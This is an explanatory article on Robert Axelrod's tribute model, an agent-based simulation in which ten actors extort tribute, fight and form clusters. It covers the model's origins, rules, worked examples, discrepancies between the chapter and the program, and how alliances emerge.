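# Axelrod's tribute model of the emergence of new political actors

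## What was the tribute model built to explain?

The tribute model is a computer simulation of international politics that Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, wrote in 1992 and 1993. Its ten actors, each comparable to an independent state, demand payments from one another under threat of war. Each payment and each war changes how willing the actors are to support each other in the next war. Over a thousand simulated years, groups of actors come to attack and defend together. Axelrod wanted to know whether such a group had become a new political actor, roughly as the thirteen American colonies became the United States.

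Political scientists had various accounts of how states form, but, as Axelrod complained in *A Model for the Emergence of New Political Actors* (1995), they had no formal model in which new actors arose from the workings of the model itself. Their main formal tool was game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game theorist starts by listing the players. The list might be Britain and thirteen colonies for the diplomacy of 1770, and would include the United States for that of 1800, but nothing that happens inside the first game turns the colonies into a single player. Game theorists do study coalitions, but these are usually groupings of players already on the list, and game theorists seldom need to ask whether a coalition has itself become a player. Axelrod saw a similar gap in biology, where researchers had long taken many-celled organisms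 for granted and so had no rigorous theory of how single cells came to form them.

His alternative was an agent-based model. As Axtell explained in *Why Agents?* (2000), the modeller writes a program containing a population of agents, each with its own data (such as its wealth) and rules of behaviour, then runs it and observes how the agents interact. Running the program is the only way to "solve" the model. A well-known example, which Axelrod described in *Advancing the Art of Simulation in the Social Sciences* (2005), is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of housing. Schelling placed families at random and had a family move only if more than a third of its immediate neighbours were of a different type. Very segregated neighbourhoods formed even though every family tolerated living on a mixed street.

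Segregation in Schelling's model is an emergent property, a term that Axelrod (1997), in *The Complexity of Cooperation*, used for the large-scale effects of agents who interact only locally. Some complexity theorists would also require the effect to be surprising, but Axelrod asked whom it should surprise. In his sense, a group emerges in the tribute model if nobody wrote a rule for forming it. The rules cover when an actor demands payment, when it pays and whose fights it joins, so any lasting group must result from those choices. Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for complex systems research in New Mexico, were closely associated with this "bottom-up" approach, and part of Axelrod's funding came through the institute.

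### The end of the Cold War

Axelrod had wondered since college how separate units give up their independence to form a larger one, and events around 1990 made the question pressing. In 1989 his work on an American arms-control committee took him to Estonia, then a Soviet republic. He asked to meet with both the Estonian nationalists and the ethnic Russians who opposed them, and learned that the two groups could not sit in the same room. Axelrod recalled that he accepted the quip at the time that the Red Army would win any conflict between Estonia and Moscow. Within two years the Soviet Union had collapsed. Yugoslavia was also breaking up, while the states of the European Common Market were forming a larger unit. These changes did not fit a theory that took the list of countries as fixed.

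Axelrod also had a practical concern, the tragedy of the commons, in which many independent users of a shared resource ruin it because nobody can enforce their common interest in preserving it. National governments can limit overuse within their borders, but no comparably effective actor existed for the planet. Axelrod saw the formation of larger political actors as a major way to solve the problem, though not a certain one. He pointed out that the Soviet government had the power to control its factories' pollution and chose not to use it.

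According to comments at the head of the source code, *Tribute40.p* on the Complexity of Cooperation Web Site, programming began on 21 October 1992. Version 3.0, begun on 13 January 1993, is labelled "Loyalty", the program's word for commitment, which is the share of its wealth that one actor contributes when it joins another's fight. Version 3.1 required allies to form an unbroken chain of neighbours. The extortion therefore seems to have come first, and the mechanism that ties actors into groups about twelve weeks later. Axelrod circulated the results in November 1993 as a Santa Fe Institute working paper, *A Model of the Emergence of New Political Actors*. They appeared in 1995 as a chapter of *Artificial Societies*, edited by Nigel Gilbert and Rosaria Conte, and Axelrod reprinted the chapter with a new preface in *The Complexity of Cooperation* in 1997.

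### From cooperation to extortion

Axelrod was already famous for a very different model, based on the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. As Axelrod recounted in *Agent-Based Modeling as a Bridge Between Disciplines* (2006), he invited game theorists and amateurs to submit strategies for repeated play and ran them against each other in computer tournaments. The winner was the simplest entry, Tit for Tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. He concluded that egoists can sustain cooperation through reciprocity if they expect to keep meeting.

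The players in those tournaments were equals and met two at a time. In the summer of 1995 the United Nations invited Axelrod to present the work to representatives of the warring factions of the former Yugoslavia. They had many critical questions, and told him that their conflicts involved fifteen sides with unequal power. By then he had a model that allowed for both. In the tribute model, the basic transaction is a threat, and wealth is both money and fighting strength. The gap between rich and poor actors grows out of their own dealings, and whole alliances go to war. As in the earlier work, the actors follow simple rules of thumb, because Axelrod thought fully rational calculation would be virtually impossible in such a complex setting.

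Axelrod drew on the work of the sociologist Charles Tilly in choosing extortion. Tilly argued in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985) that European states have more in common with protection rackets than with a social contract. He defined a racketeer as someone who creates a threat and then charges to reduce it. In his view, governments often fit this definition because they provoke or invent some of the foreign dangers they offer protection from, and because their own taxation and repression are often the largest threat their citizens face.

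Tilly's idealised history starts with a great lord who fights well enough to dominate a territory. War needs men, weapons, food and money, so the lord extracts them from the people who live there. To extract reliably, the lord has to eliminate, neutralise or buy off local rivals, and the effort leaves behind tax offices, courts and police forces. The result is a state, which according to Tilly none of the participants had set out to create. This unintended outcome is the part of his thesis that best suits a bottom-up model.

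The people who pay can gain something too. Tilly illustrated this with an example from the economic historian Frederic Lane. A prince who spends 50 million pounds keeping enemies out and subjects in line, and collects 75 million in taxes, makes a profit of 25 million. A merchant who pays 10 pounds of those taxes has a 5-pound advantage over foreign competitors who pay their own princes 15 for the same access to markets. Extortion can thus give its victim a stake in the extorter's strength, which helps make sense of the tribute model's rule that a payment raises the commitment of payer and receiver to each other.

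Axelrod took little more than the threat and the payment from Tilly's account. His model has no tax offices, lenders or courts, so it relies on commitment where Tilly's account relies on organisation. Strong actors in the model also never disarm weak ones, whereas Tilly saw the disarming of rival lords as central to making a state. Tilly's history therefore supports the model's premise that larger political units can be built through coercion, but gives much less support to the mechanism by which Axelrod's actors combine. Even the support for the premise is weaker than it may appear, since Tilly warned that his essay offered "no evidence worthy of the name" and presented it as a condensed argument from earlier historical work.

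The tribute model's most striking omission is conquest. Its wars destroy wealth, but no territory changes hands. Conquest was the main driving force in a simulation that Thomas Cusack and Richard Stoll published in 1990. Axelrod deliberately left it out because each territory had to survive as a separate actor for sets of actors to have a chance of combining. His reasoning is sound. When one actor conquers another, there is one fewer actor and the winner is larger but otherwise the same. Simulating this can show how a single actor grows, but not how several come to act as one.

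Axelrod described the typical product of his model as an empire, in which a core unit dominates its neighbours. His examples were Rome, China, and Russia, which expanded from a small core around Moscow. All three annexed land on a huge scale, but the model can represent only the part of imperial history in which subject peoples keep their own rulers and pay tribute.

### An existence proof

Axelrod called the model an "existence proof" that simple local rules can generate a higher level of organisation. In mathematics, one can prove that a kind of thing exists by producing a single example, and a simulation can do the same. Axelrod's standard example was the Game of Life, a program by the mathematician John Conway in which a few very simple rules produce extremely complex behaviour. According to Axtell, if a model with assumptions A produces result R, the modeller has established "R if A".

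Such a proof is useful against the claim that independent units can never form a larger unit without a founding contract, a shared culture or a planner. A single run in which they do, with none of these assumed, shows that the claim does not follow from the units' independence alone.

A single run cannot show how much the assumptions A could change before the result R disappeared. Axtell noted that finding this out requires running the program many times while varying the assumptions. A single run also cannot show that R is typical under A. Axelrod's 1995 chapter describes five runs. Ten years later, he recommended doing several dozen with identical settings before deciding which results are typical and which are flukes.

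Joshua Epstein, a pioneer of agent-based social science, is well known for the motto that if you haven't grown a pattern in a simulation, you haven't explained it. But in *Inverse Generative Social Science*, Epstein (2023) rejected the converse, that growing a pattern is enough to explain it. Many sets of rules, some of them absurd, may grow the same pattern, so a set that grows it is only a candidate explanation. Choosing between candidates takes evidence about how the real units behave. By this standard, the tribute model makes extortion plus commitment a candidate explanation of how political units merge. It could not show that states did form this way, still less that they had to.

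Axelrod kept his own claims within these limits. In the 1997 preface he disclaimed any idea that the model was "either realistic or very general". He also admitted that it was the most complicated model in the book, and that he had needed a number of specific assumptions to make new actors appear. An existence proof from elaborate rules is as valid as one from simple rules, but we learn less from it, because every extra assumption in A narrows the conditions under which anyone has seen R.

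### What counts as a new actor

To show that new political actors can emerge in a simulation, Axelrod also needed a way to identify one, since simulated states that often fight on the same side might only be allies. He set out three criteria, drawing largely on international law and on how existing states decide whether to recognise new ones, and illustrated them with the United States.

| Criterion | Its parts | The thirteen colonies |
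|---|---|---|
| Effective control over subordinates | Little rebellion | Only low levels of rebellion, at least until the Civil War |
| | No independent foreign policy | A ban on treaties between single states and other nations |
| Collective action | The strong protect the weak | Federal interests prevail over state interests in certain important domains |
| | Joint foreign policy | A common policy in matters of war and peace |
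| Recognition by others | The new unit counts as an actor | France, Britain and other nations recognise its independence |

The two entries on foreign policy are separate tests. A set of states that had no dealings with outsiders would satisfy the ban on independent policy without having a joint one. Recognition differs from both because it depends on outsiders. In his essay, Tilly similarly adopts the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe's view that legitimacy is the probability that other authorities will act to confirm a given authority's decisions, and that it depends rather little on the consent of the governed.

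The American case fits the list imperfectly. For the colonies, Axelrod renamed the second criterion "collective control over some important resources" and replaced protection of the weak by the strong with federal supremacy. In his account, the colonies united against the British by giving up part of their autonomy, then gave up more to build a nation, whereas in the tribute model the strong extract tribute from their neighbours. Axelrod conceded that the United States was "hardly typical" and used it to show what a fully formed political actor looks like.

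Axelrod thought the list might prove as valuable as any model that satisfied it, and it does require a modeller to define success in advance. But the list is qualitative. He gave no figure for how little rebellion there must be, or for how often a member may act independently abroad before the group stops being one actor.

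## How does the model work, step by step?

*Building New Political Actors* (Axelrod, 1995), the online version of Axelrod's chapter, explains the rules of the tribute model in prose. The Pascal program that implements them is on the Complexity of Cooperation Web Site. In *Tribute README*, Axelrod (1996) called the program "almost" self-documenting for anyone who has studied the paper. A programmer needs both the paper and the program, because the paper leaves out some details, such as what happens in a tie, and the program's settings differ from those of the main runs.

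### One year in the model

Ten actors stand in a circle, so each has exactly two neighbours. Axelrod began with a line, which keeps the data easier to analyse than a map would, and joined its ends so that no actor would be at an edge. A run then proceeds as follows:

1. Give each actor a random starting wealth between 300 and 500, with every value equally likely. Set each actor's commitment to itself at 100% and to everyone else at zero.
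2. Pick one actor at random to be active.
3. List the actors from which it could demand tribute. For each of them, work out who would join either side in a fight, and calculate a score for how attractive the target is.
4. If the best score is above zero, the active actor demands tribute from that target. Otherwise it does nothing.
5. The target compares what it would lose in a fight with what it would have to pay, and does whichever costs it less.
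6. Move or destroy the wealth accordingly, and adjust the commitments.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until there have been three activations. Then add the harvest of 20 to every actor's wealth, which ends the year.

A typical run of 1,000 years took 23 seconds on Axelrod's Macintosh.

Only the starting wealths and the choice of active actors are random. The random choice of actors represents the idea that ambitious leaders and disputes arise at random. The program makes the three draws independently, so the same actor can be active more than once in a year, which happens in 28% of years. On average, an actor gets a turn about every three years and four months.

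The harvest is small compared with the tribute. A payment of 250 equals twelve and a half years of an actor's harvests. Over 1,000 years, though, an actor that never paid, received or fought would collect 20,000, and the program records this figure for every actor as a benchmark. The harvest is also the only source of new wealth, since tribute only moves wealth between actors and fights destroy it.

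### Choosing a target

The scoring rule is easiest to follow before any actor has allies. The demander first calculates how vulnerable the target is:

vulnerability = (demander's wealth − target's wealth) ÷ demander's wealth

It then multiplies this by the possible payment, which is 250, or all the target has if it has less:

score = vulnerability × possible payment

Suppose the demander has 500 and its neighbours have 400 and 300. The richer neighbour has a vulnerability of 0.2 and a score of 50, and the poorer one has a vulnerability of 0.4 and a score of 100, so the demander picks the poorer one. If both neighbours are at least as rich as the demander, neither score is positive and it makes no demand. An actor with no wealth scores zero, so no one demands tribute from it until the next harvest.

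Axelrod wanted the rule to favour targets weak enough that they might pay, or at least do little damage if they fight, but rich enough to be worth threatening. At the start of a run, every actor can afford the full 250, so the demander picks its weaker neighbour. What a target can pay starts to matter when some actors fall below 250. If targets of every wealth were available, the highest-scoring target for a lone demander with at least 500 would have exactly 250, just enough for the full payment. For a poorer demander, it would have half the demander's own wealth.

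### Paying and fighting

If the target pays, the whole sum goes to the demander. Allies whose support made the threat effective get no share.

If the target refuses, the two sides fight, and each loses an amount equal to 25% of the other's strength. Axelrod based this rule on the work of Frederick Lanchester, who in 1916 published equations for combat losses. When an actor with 400 fights one with 300, the stronger loses 75 and the weaker loses 100, which leaves them with 325 and 200. Their combined wealth falls from 700 to 525, and the gap between them grows from 100 to 125. Under the standard rules, every fight destroys a quarter of the wealth that the two sides put into it and widens the gap between them by a quarter.

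The target fights only if it would lose less by fighting than by paying. In the example, the actor with 300 would lose 100 by fighting and 250 by paying, so it fights. If the two amounts are equal, it pays.

### When does a lone target pay?

A target without allies that fights would lose a quarter of the strength of the demander's side, or everything it has if that is less. Paying takes at most 250, and never more than the target has. If the demander's side has a strength of 1,000 or more, a quarter of that is at least 250, so the target would lose at least as much by fighting as by paying. A lone target therefore always pays such a demander, however rich the target is.

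When the strength of the demander's side is below 1,000, a lone target pays if its wealth is at most a quarter of that strength, and otherwise fights. A target that poor would lose everything whether it fought or paid, and it pays when the losses are equal.

Under these conditions, targets always fight rather than pay at the starting wealths. The richest possible demander has 500, so a target would lose at most a quarter of that, 125, by fighting. Even the poorest possible target has 300, so it would lose 250 by paying. An actor that started with 500 and gained wealth only from its harvests would need 25 years to reach 1,000.

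The demander does not take any of this into account. Axelrod gave the example of an actor with 500 that makes a demand of a neighbour with 400 because the score is positive. The neighbour would lose 125 by fighting, less than it would lose by paying, so it refuses. The demander loses 100 in the fight and gets no tribute, so it would have been better off doing nothing. Axelrod called such actors overconfident, and pointed out that the problem disappears if both start with more than 1,000.

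The scoring rule makes the mistake likely. For a lone demander with less than 1,000, the most attractive target would have either 250 or half the demander's own wealth. Both amounts are more than a quarter of the demander's wealth, so a lone target with either will fight. A demander following the rule can reliably collect tribute only once it is strong enough that every lone target pays.

A poorer demander can still extract tribute by fighting its target repeatedly. Suppose an actor with 500 makes three demands of a neighbour with 300 before the next harvest. The first fight leaves them with 425 and 175, and the second with about 381 and 69. The target now has less than a quarter of the demander's wealth, so it responds to the third demand by handing over all it has. The demander ends with 450, 50 less than it started with, but the two actors now have a commitment of 10% to each other, which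 may help the demander with later demands.

### How allies join

Once actors have commitments, the demander and the target no longer fight alone. Every other actor joins whichever of the two it is more committed to, or stays neutral if it is equally committed to both. Its commitments to either side's allies do not affect this choice.

An ally contributes only part of its wealth. An actor with 400 that is 30% committed to the target adds 120 to the target's side. In general:

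strength of a side = leader's wealth + the sum of (commitment to the leader × wealth) for each ally

The leader is the demander or the target. These strengths replace the two actors' individual wealth in the formula for vulnerability. The possible payment still depends only on the target's wealth, because its allies do not help it pay.

Minta Gómez (2024), in *Complex Behaviors in Artificial Societies*, a physics thesis that rebuilt the model in Python, wrote out the losses as equations. In words, they are:

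loss of a side = 25% × strength of the other side

loss of a member = loss of its side × (its contribution ÷ strength of its side)

All members of a side therefore lose the same fraction of what they contribute. The wealth that an ally holds back is safe.

To keep fights similar to wars on land, Axelrod required allies to form an unbroken chain of neighbours. Under this rule of contiguity, an actor can always make a demand of either neighbour, but can target a more distant actor only if everyone in between joins its side.

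In Axelrod's example, actor 5 can make a demand on actor 8 only if actors 6 and 7, which stand between them, are both more committed to 5 than to 8. If actor 7 is equally committed to 5 and 8, it stays neutral and actor 5 cannot make the demand. If actor 5 does make the demand, actor 10 can help actor 8 only if actor 9 does too.

These numbers are invented to show the calculation. Actors 4, 6 and 7 have each been reduced to a wealth of 100. Actor 6 is 60% committed to actor 5, and actor 7 is 40% committed to it. On the other side, actors 9 and 10 are 30% and 20% committed to actor 8. There are no other commitments, so actors 1 to 4 stay neutral.

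| Actor | Role | Wealth before | Commitment to leader | Contribution | Loss | Wealth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Demander | 900 | 100% | 900 | 112.5 | 787.5 |
| 6 | Demander's ally | 100 | 60% | 60 | 7.5 | 92.5 |
| 7 | Demander's ally | 100 | 40% | 40 | 5 | 95 |
| 8 | Target | 300 | 100% | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| 9 | Target's ally | 400 | 30% | 120 | 60 | 340 |
| 10 | Target's ally | 400 | 20% | 80 | 40 | 360 |

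The demander's side has a strength of 1,000 and the target's side has 500, so the vulnerability is 0.5 and the score is 125. Actors 4, 6 and 7 have so little to pay that none of them scores more than 90. Actor 5 therefore demands tribute from actor 8.

Actor 8 now works out its own loss. The attackers would do 250 of damage, and actor 8 supplies 300 of the defenders' 500, so it would bear 60% of the damage, or 150. Paying would cost 250, so it fights, though it would have paid if it had been alone. The defenders do 125 of damage, and actor 5 bears 90% of it because it supplies 90% of the attackers' strength.

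The need for an unbroken chain can also shut out a willing ally. Suppose actor 5 makes a demand of actor 6, and actor 4 is strongly committed to actor 6. Because actor 5 sits between them, actor 4 can help only if every actor the other way round the circle, from actor 7 through actors 10 and 1 to actor 3, also joins actor 6's side.

In the program, the demander searches outward for targets, first in one direction and then in the other. The search stops at the first actor with no commitment to the demander, because that actor would never join the demander, which therefore couldn't reach anyone beyond. If two targets have the same score, the demander keeps the one it found first.

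Anyone rebuilding the model should recalculate the alliances after the demander has chosen its target, because the search works through several candidates and the strengths stored at the end are those of the last one, which may not be the target. According to the change log on the Complexity of Cooperation Web Site, Axelrod made a correction of this kind after run 23, when he moved the calculation to the point where the target decides to correct the strength of the target's side.

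### How commitment changes

An actor's commitment to another rises by 10 percentage points when it pays the other tribute (subservience), when it receives tribute from the other (protection), or when the two fight on the same side (friendship). It falls by 10 points when they fight on opposite sides (hostility). It always stays between 0 and 100%.

Axelrod reasoned that an actor that pays tribute probably comes partly under the receiver's political control and has to assist it. His example of a state supporting its patron was the entry of many Latin American countries into the Second World War after Pearl Harbor. He also reasoned that the receiver wants to protect a source of income. He cited the United States and South Korea after the Korean War as an example of states that had fought together, and France and Germany after the First World War as an example of former enemies.

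Axelrod cited evidence for the rules on friendship and hostility, from a study he had published with D. S. Bennett in 1993, but none for the two effects of tribute. The tribute rules are more surprising, since one might expect extortion to make the victim resentful. In the model, a payment always brings the two actors closer, even if it leaves the payer with nothing.

Commitment is always symmetric, so any two actors are equally committed to each other. Both commitments start at zero, and any event that changes one changes the other by the same amount. These events always involve both actors, since either one pays tribute to the other or the two fight on the same side or on opposite sides.

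The symmetry depends on that starting point. The program can also start with random commitments. It then draws a separate number for each direction, so actor 3 might be 70% committed to actor 4 while actor 4 is only 20% committed to actor 3. The rules would preserve this difference until one of the two commitments reached zero or 100%.

When two actors are equally committed to each other, the poorer one gets more military support from the relationship because each contributes a percentage of its wealth. If an actor with wealth of 5,000 and an actor with 200 are 10% committed to each other, the richer one contributes 500 to the poorer one's fights and gets 20 in return. The richer actor may, however, also collect tribute from the poorer one.

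A payment affects only the commitment between the payer and the receiver, whereas a fight affects the commitments between every pair of participants, and clusters grow out of these changes. For example, actors 6 and 7 had no commitment to each other before the fight between actors 5 and 8, and end up 10% committed because they were on the same side. If five actors fight the other five, commitment rises in 20 pairs and falls in 25, except in pairs already at the limits.

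The lower limit also means that a long history of fighting does not make it harder for two actors to build commitment later. Two actors that have fought each other twenty times may have a commitment of zero, just like two that have never met, and a single payment raises either pair to 10%. Starting from zero, a pair reaches 50%, the level that Axelrod required for a cluster, after five payments between them or fights on the same side. It reaches 100% after ten, provided the two never fight each other in between.

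### What the actors know and ignore

Every actor knows the wealth and commitments of all the others, which Axelrod called common knowledge. He acknowledged that real governments can estimate each other's wealth fairly well but find commitments harder to predict. In the model, allies join automatically and the same strengths always produce the same losses, so no war can result from a mistake about who will fight or how strong they are.

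The demander could predict whether its target will pay, because it knows every number in the target's calculation and the calculation is always the same. The standard rule does not use this prediction. This was Axelrod's choice rather than a limit on computing power, since the program also includes a variant in which actors make demands only of targets that would find it cheaper to pay than to fight.

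Axelrod justified using rules of thumb by the complexity of the setting, but the standard rules are much simpler than that complexity requires. The target counts only its own immediate loss, not its allies' losses. Neither the target nor the demander considers how a payment or a fight will change their commitments, although those changes determine who will help them later. Allies make no decision, so an actor can lose wealth in a war that it had no part in starting and that brings it no tribute.

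The demander also cannot back down. Axelrod assumed that it always carries out its threat, reasoning that it needs to protect its reputation. When the actor with 400 refuses to pay the actor with 500, the demander would lose 100 by fighting and nothing by walking away. A demander that cared only about its immediate wealth would walk away, and since every first demand is refused, the first wars would not happen. The program does not track reputations, so an actor that backed down would not become easier to defy. Axelrod's assumption is reasonable for states that deal with each other repeatedly, but it does not follow from the model's other rules.

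### Where the chapter and the program differ

The online chapter contains an error in the scoring rule that would change the model. It gives the possible payment as the "maximum" of the target's wealth and 250. The program uses the minimum, and Axelrod wrote "the lesser" in the 1997 printed version.

A programmer who used the maximum of 250 and the target's wealth, instead of the minimum, would make demanders choose the wrong targets. If a demander has 2,000, its neighbours have 300 and 1,000, and nobody has allies, the minimum gives scores of 212.5 for the poorer neighbour and 125 for the richer one. The maximum gives 255 and 500, so the demander picks the richer neighbour as though it could collect 1,000, although it would receive only 250.

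The other discrepancy, which Axelrod did not correct in the printed book, is in a footnote about fights in which one side has less wealth than it is due to lose. In the example, an actor with 400 fights an actor with 50. The stronger could do 100 of damage, but the weaker has only 50 to lose, half as much. Under the footnote's rule, the weaker actor's damage to the stronger should then be halved too. That damage would be a quarter of 50, or 12.5, so halving it gives 6.25, but the footnote gives the result as 12.5. The program also produces 12.5, because it limits the weaker actor's loss to 50 without reducing the stronger actor's loss.

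This disagreement doesn't affect the standard model, because the fight would never happen. The actor with 50 would lose everything whether it fought or paid, so it would pay. The same is true when there are allies. A side's calculated loss can exceed its wealth only if its opponents are more than four times as strong, and in that case the target expects to lose all its own wealth by fighting, so it pays. The limit on losses matters only if the target follows a different rule, such as never paying. The loss formula in Minta Gómez's Python code has no such limit, which is harmless for the same reason. The remark in the thesis that fights hurt the stronger side more is a slip, since it contradicts the thesis's own equations.

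The settings in the online program need more attention, because three of them differ from those of the main runs:

| Setting | Main runs | Online program |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 10 | 10 |
| Starting wealth | 300 to 500 | 300 to 500 |
| Activations per year | 3 | 3 |
| Full tribute | 250 | 250 |
| Loss in a fight | 25% of the other side's strength | 25% of the other side's strength |
| Change in commitment | 10 points | 10 points |
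| Harvest per actor | 20 | 20 |
| Length of a run | 1,000 years | 100 years |
| Number of populations | 5 | 10 |
| Starting commitments | None | 10% between actors 3 and 5 |

Axelrod explained that users set up a run by changing the constants at the top of the program, so the online copy probably still has the settings from a later experiment on starting commitments. The last entry in its change log, for version 4.0, mentions new options for such commitments. To repeat the main runs, a user has to set Year_max to 1000 and init_loyalty to 0. If init_loyalty is left unchanged, actors 3 and 5 start as partial allies, so the groups no longer form from fully independent actors.

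## How do separate actors become clusters?

A cluster starts with a single tie. In year 9 of population 1, the first of the five main runs, actor 5 made its first demand, which was on its neighbour actor 4. Actor 4 fought and, because it was weaker, lost more than actor 5. In year 10 actor 5 got another turn and repeated the demand, and actor 4 paid. The payment raised their commitment to each other from zero to 10%.

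Axelrod attributed the payment to the damage from the first fight, but that fight alone can't have been enough. Even an actor that started with the minimum of 300 would have had 480 by year 10, after nine harvests, and actor 5 was too poor to destroy more than 165 of this in one fight. Actor 4 would pay only if its wealth had fallen to about a quarter of actor 5's, or about 170 at most. Other actors must therefore have weakened actor 4 too.

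In year 11, actor 5 demanded tribute from actor 3, two places away. The contiguity rule would have prevented this a year earlier, because actor 4 is between them and had no reason then to take a side. Now actor 4 supported actor 5, and actor 3 paid. In year 14, actor 5 targeted actor 2, three places away, with the support of actors 3 and 4. Actor 2 refused to pay, so actors 3, 4 and 5 fought it together, and the commitment between each pair of them rose by 10 points.

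Each success extended actor 5's reach by one place and gave it another ally. Actor 5 was also lucky to get four turns in six years, since the average actor gets fewer than two.

### Population 2 divides in two

Axelrod printed every commitment in population 2 for years 25 and 50. In year 25, only 9 of the 45 possible pairs had any commitment. Six of the nine were pairs of neighbours, and the actors in the other three were two or three places apart. Actors 6 and 7 had no commitment to anyone. Only actors 8 and 9 had reached 50%, the level that defines a cluster.

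By year 50 the circle had split into two clusters. Actors 8, 9, 10, 1, 2 and 3 formed one, and actors 4 to 7 formed the other. Of the 21 pairs inside the clusters, 17 were fully committed to each other, and the lowest commitment was 60%. The 24 pairs that spanned the two clusters had no commitment to each other.

A list of the events involving actor 5 helps to explain the change. These are the first seven:

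| Year | Event | Actor 5's commitment rises with | Falls with (if above zero) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Actor 4 attacks 5, with help from 3 | – | 3, 4 |
| 30 | Actor 5 pays tribute to 6 | 6 | – |
| 32 | Actor 3 attacks 4, and 5 helps 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 32 | Actor 4 attacks 5, with help from 3; 6 helps 5 | 6 | 3, 4 |
| 33 | Actor 4 attacks 3, with help from 5; 2 helps 3 | 4 | 2, 3 |
| 34 | Actor 7 pays tribute to 5 | 7 | – |
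| 35 | Actor 5 attacks 4, with help from 6 and 7; 3 helps 4 | 6, 7 | 3, 4 |

Actor 5 gained two allies through tribute payments. In year 25, it had no commitment to actor 6 or actor 7. It paid actor 6 in year 30, and actor 6 helped to defend it two years later. Actor 7 paid actor 5 in year 34 and fought for it in year 35.

Its relationship with actor 4 was much less steady. Between years 30 and 36, the two fought on opposite sides three times and on the same side three times, and their commitment moved back and forth between 20% and 30%. Commitment only determines which side an actor takes in other actors' fights, so an actor can still attack a partner it is committed to.

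The fights then grew larger. Between years 36 and 41, actors 5 and 6 defended actor 7 four times, first against five attackers and then against six. Actor 4 stayed out of all four fights. By about year 45, fights involved all ten actors, and actor 4 fought beside 5, 6 and 7.

Actor 4 probably joined actor 7's side in year 46 because of earlier tribute between them. Actor 7 had made a demand of actor 8, and actor 4 could join only if it was more committed to 7 than to 8. The list shows no earlier fight in which actors 4 and 7 were on the same side. Such a fight would almost certainly be on the list, because it would have included actor 5, which stands between them. Payments between actors 4 and 7 would not be listed, because they didn't involve actor 5.

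Early commitments did not determine which actors ended up in the same cluster. In year 25, actor 3's only commitment was to actor 4, at 20%, but in year 50 they were in opposing clusters. The division is not always as clean as in population 2. Axelrod noted that many cases had two large clusters with one or two actors belonging to both.

### Why fights build clusters quickly

Because a fight changes the commitment of every pair of participants, its effect grows quickly with the number of allies. If there are *a* actors on one side and *b* on the other:

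pairs strengthened = *a*(*a* − 1)/2 + *b*(*b* − 1)/2

pairs weakened = *a* × *b*, minus those already at zero

| Event | Pairs strengthened | Pairs weakened, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Tribute payment | 1 | 0 |
| Fight, one against one | 0 | 1 |
| Fight, three against two | 4 | 6 |
| Fight, five against five | 20 | 25 |
| Fight, six against four | 21 | 24 |

The three-against-two fight is the one in year 35 of population 2, and the six-against-four fights are those of the late 40s.

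Fighting together creates a feedback loop. When two actors fight on the same side, they become more likely to join each other's next fight, which then has more participants and changes commitments between more pairs. Any commitment between the sides shrinks at the same time, so fewer actors have a reason to stay neutral or switch sides. With five actors on each side, five fights with the same line-up are enough to complete two clusters. Tribute alone would require five payments for each of the 20 pairs within the two sides, or 100 in all. At three activations a year, that would take more than 33 years even if every activation led to a payment between the right two actors.

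Actor 5's record fits this arithmetic. Between years 25 and 50, it took part in 14 fights and 6 payments. Its commitment to another actor was due to rise 32 times, 26 of them because of fights, including 12 from the four fights that involved ten actors. Minta Gómez found the same imbalance in the 2024 rebuild of the model, where fights changed commitments more than payments did because they could involve many actors at once.

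The loop also works because commitment never fades with time, so five shared fights have the same effect whether they happen over five years or five hundred.

### Can clusters form without tribute?

If clusters form mainly through fights, extortion might not be necessary. Axelrod tested this with a variation in which actors made demands without regard to wealth and every target fought, so nobody ever paid. Two clear clusters still formed, and one of them ended up with virtually all the wealth.

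This seems to show that "pay or else" is not what causes clustering, but the result depends on the actors' starting commitments, which the chapter does not state. They cannot all have been zero. If they were, nobody would have joined either side, so every fight would have been one against one, and the table shows that such a fight strengthens no pairs. Without payments, commitments would have stayed at zero for the whole run.

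The program on the Complexity of Cooperation Web Site suggests an answer. Its change log describes the random-demand rule as a way of checking a "loyalty only variant", and the same version added an option for random starting commitments. Under this option, each actor's commitment to every other actor is equally likely to be any multiple of 10% from 0 to 100%. If Axelrod used it, the actors began the run with an average commitment of 50% to each other. The variation would then show that fighting sorts existing commitments into two opposed groups, but not that independent actors can form clusters without tribute.

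Allies join a leader in a fight only if they already have some commitment to it. A fight can therefore create a tie between two actors that support the same leader, but it can't connect a group to an actor that has no tie with any of its members. Tribute can, because a demander can take payment from a neighbour to which it has no commitment. In the standard model, tribute makes the first ties and links unconnected groups, while fights add ties within each group.

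One of Minta Gómez's experiments supports this account. When fighting cost nothing, targets always preferred fighting to paying tribute, and commitments did not develop. The joining rule predicts this result because the actors started with no commitments.

First ties can also form without tribute, as in a simulation by Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose (2008), *Dynamics of alliance formation and the egalitarian revolution*, of apes or early humans competing for status or mates. The individuals have "affinities", which resemble commitments but can be negative and fade over time. All affinities start at zero. Affinity then falls between opponents in a fight and rises between individuals on the same side, by more if they win.

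Alliances formed under some conditions because bystanders sometimes helped individuals for whom they had no affinity. In the standard settings, a bystander deciding whether to help such an individual did so 5% of the time. As Gavrilets and colleagues raised this baseline, the population changed abruptly from having no alliances to having at least one whose members always supported each other. Making the group larger or slowing the decay of affinities had a similar effect.

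Clustering needs some way to form the first ties and a rule that fighting together strengthens them. Extortion forms the first ties in the tribute model, but random helpfulness can also form them. The always-fight variation and the alliance model are both evidence against "pay or else" as the general cause of clustering, though in Axelrod's main runs no cluster could have started without it.

### How much is commitment worth?

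In another variation, Axelrod gave two neighbours a 10% commitment to each other, left all other commitments at zero and ran the standard rules. Even this small commitment grew until the two were fully committed to each other, and both tended to prosper.

In a simplified example, all ten actors have 400, and actors 4 and 5 are 10% committed to each other. If actor 4 makes a demand of actor 3, actor 5 contributes 40, so their side has 440 against actor 3's 400, which gives actor 3 a score of about 23. If actor 4 considers actor 5, both sides have 400 and the score is zero. Actor 4 therefore demands tribute from actor 3, the outsider. An outsider considering actor 4 would face 440 with 400, so it makes no demand. This small commitment leads the partners to make demands of outsiders and protects them from their neighbours. Each time they fight on the same side, their commitment rises by another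 10 percentage points.

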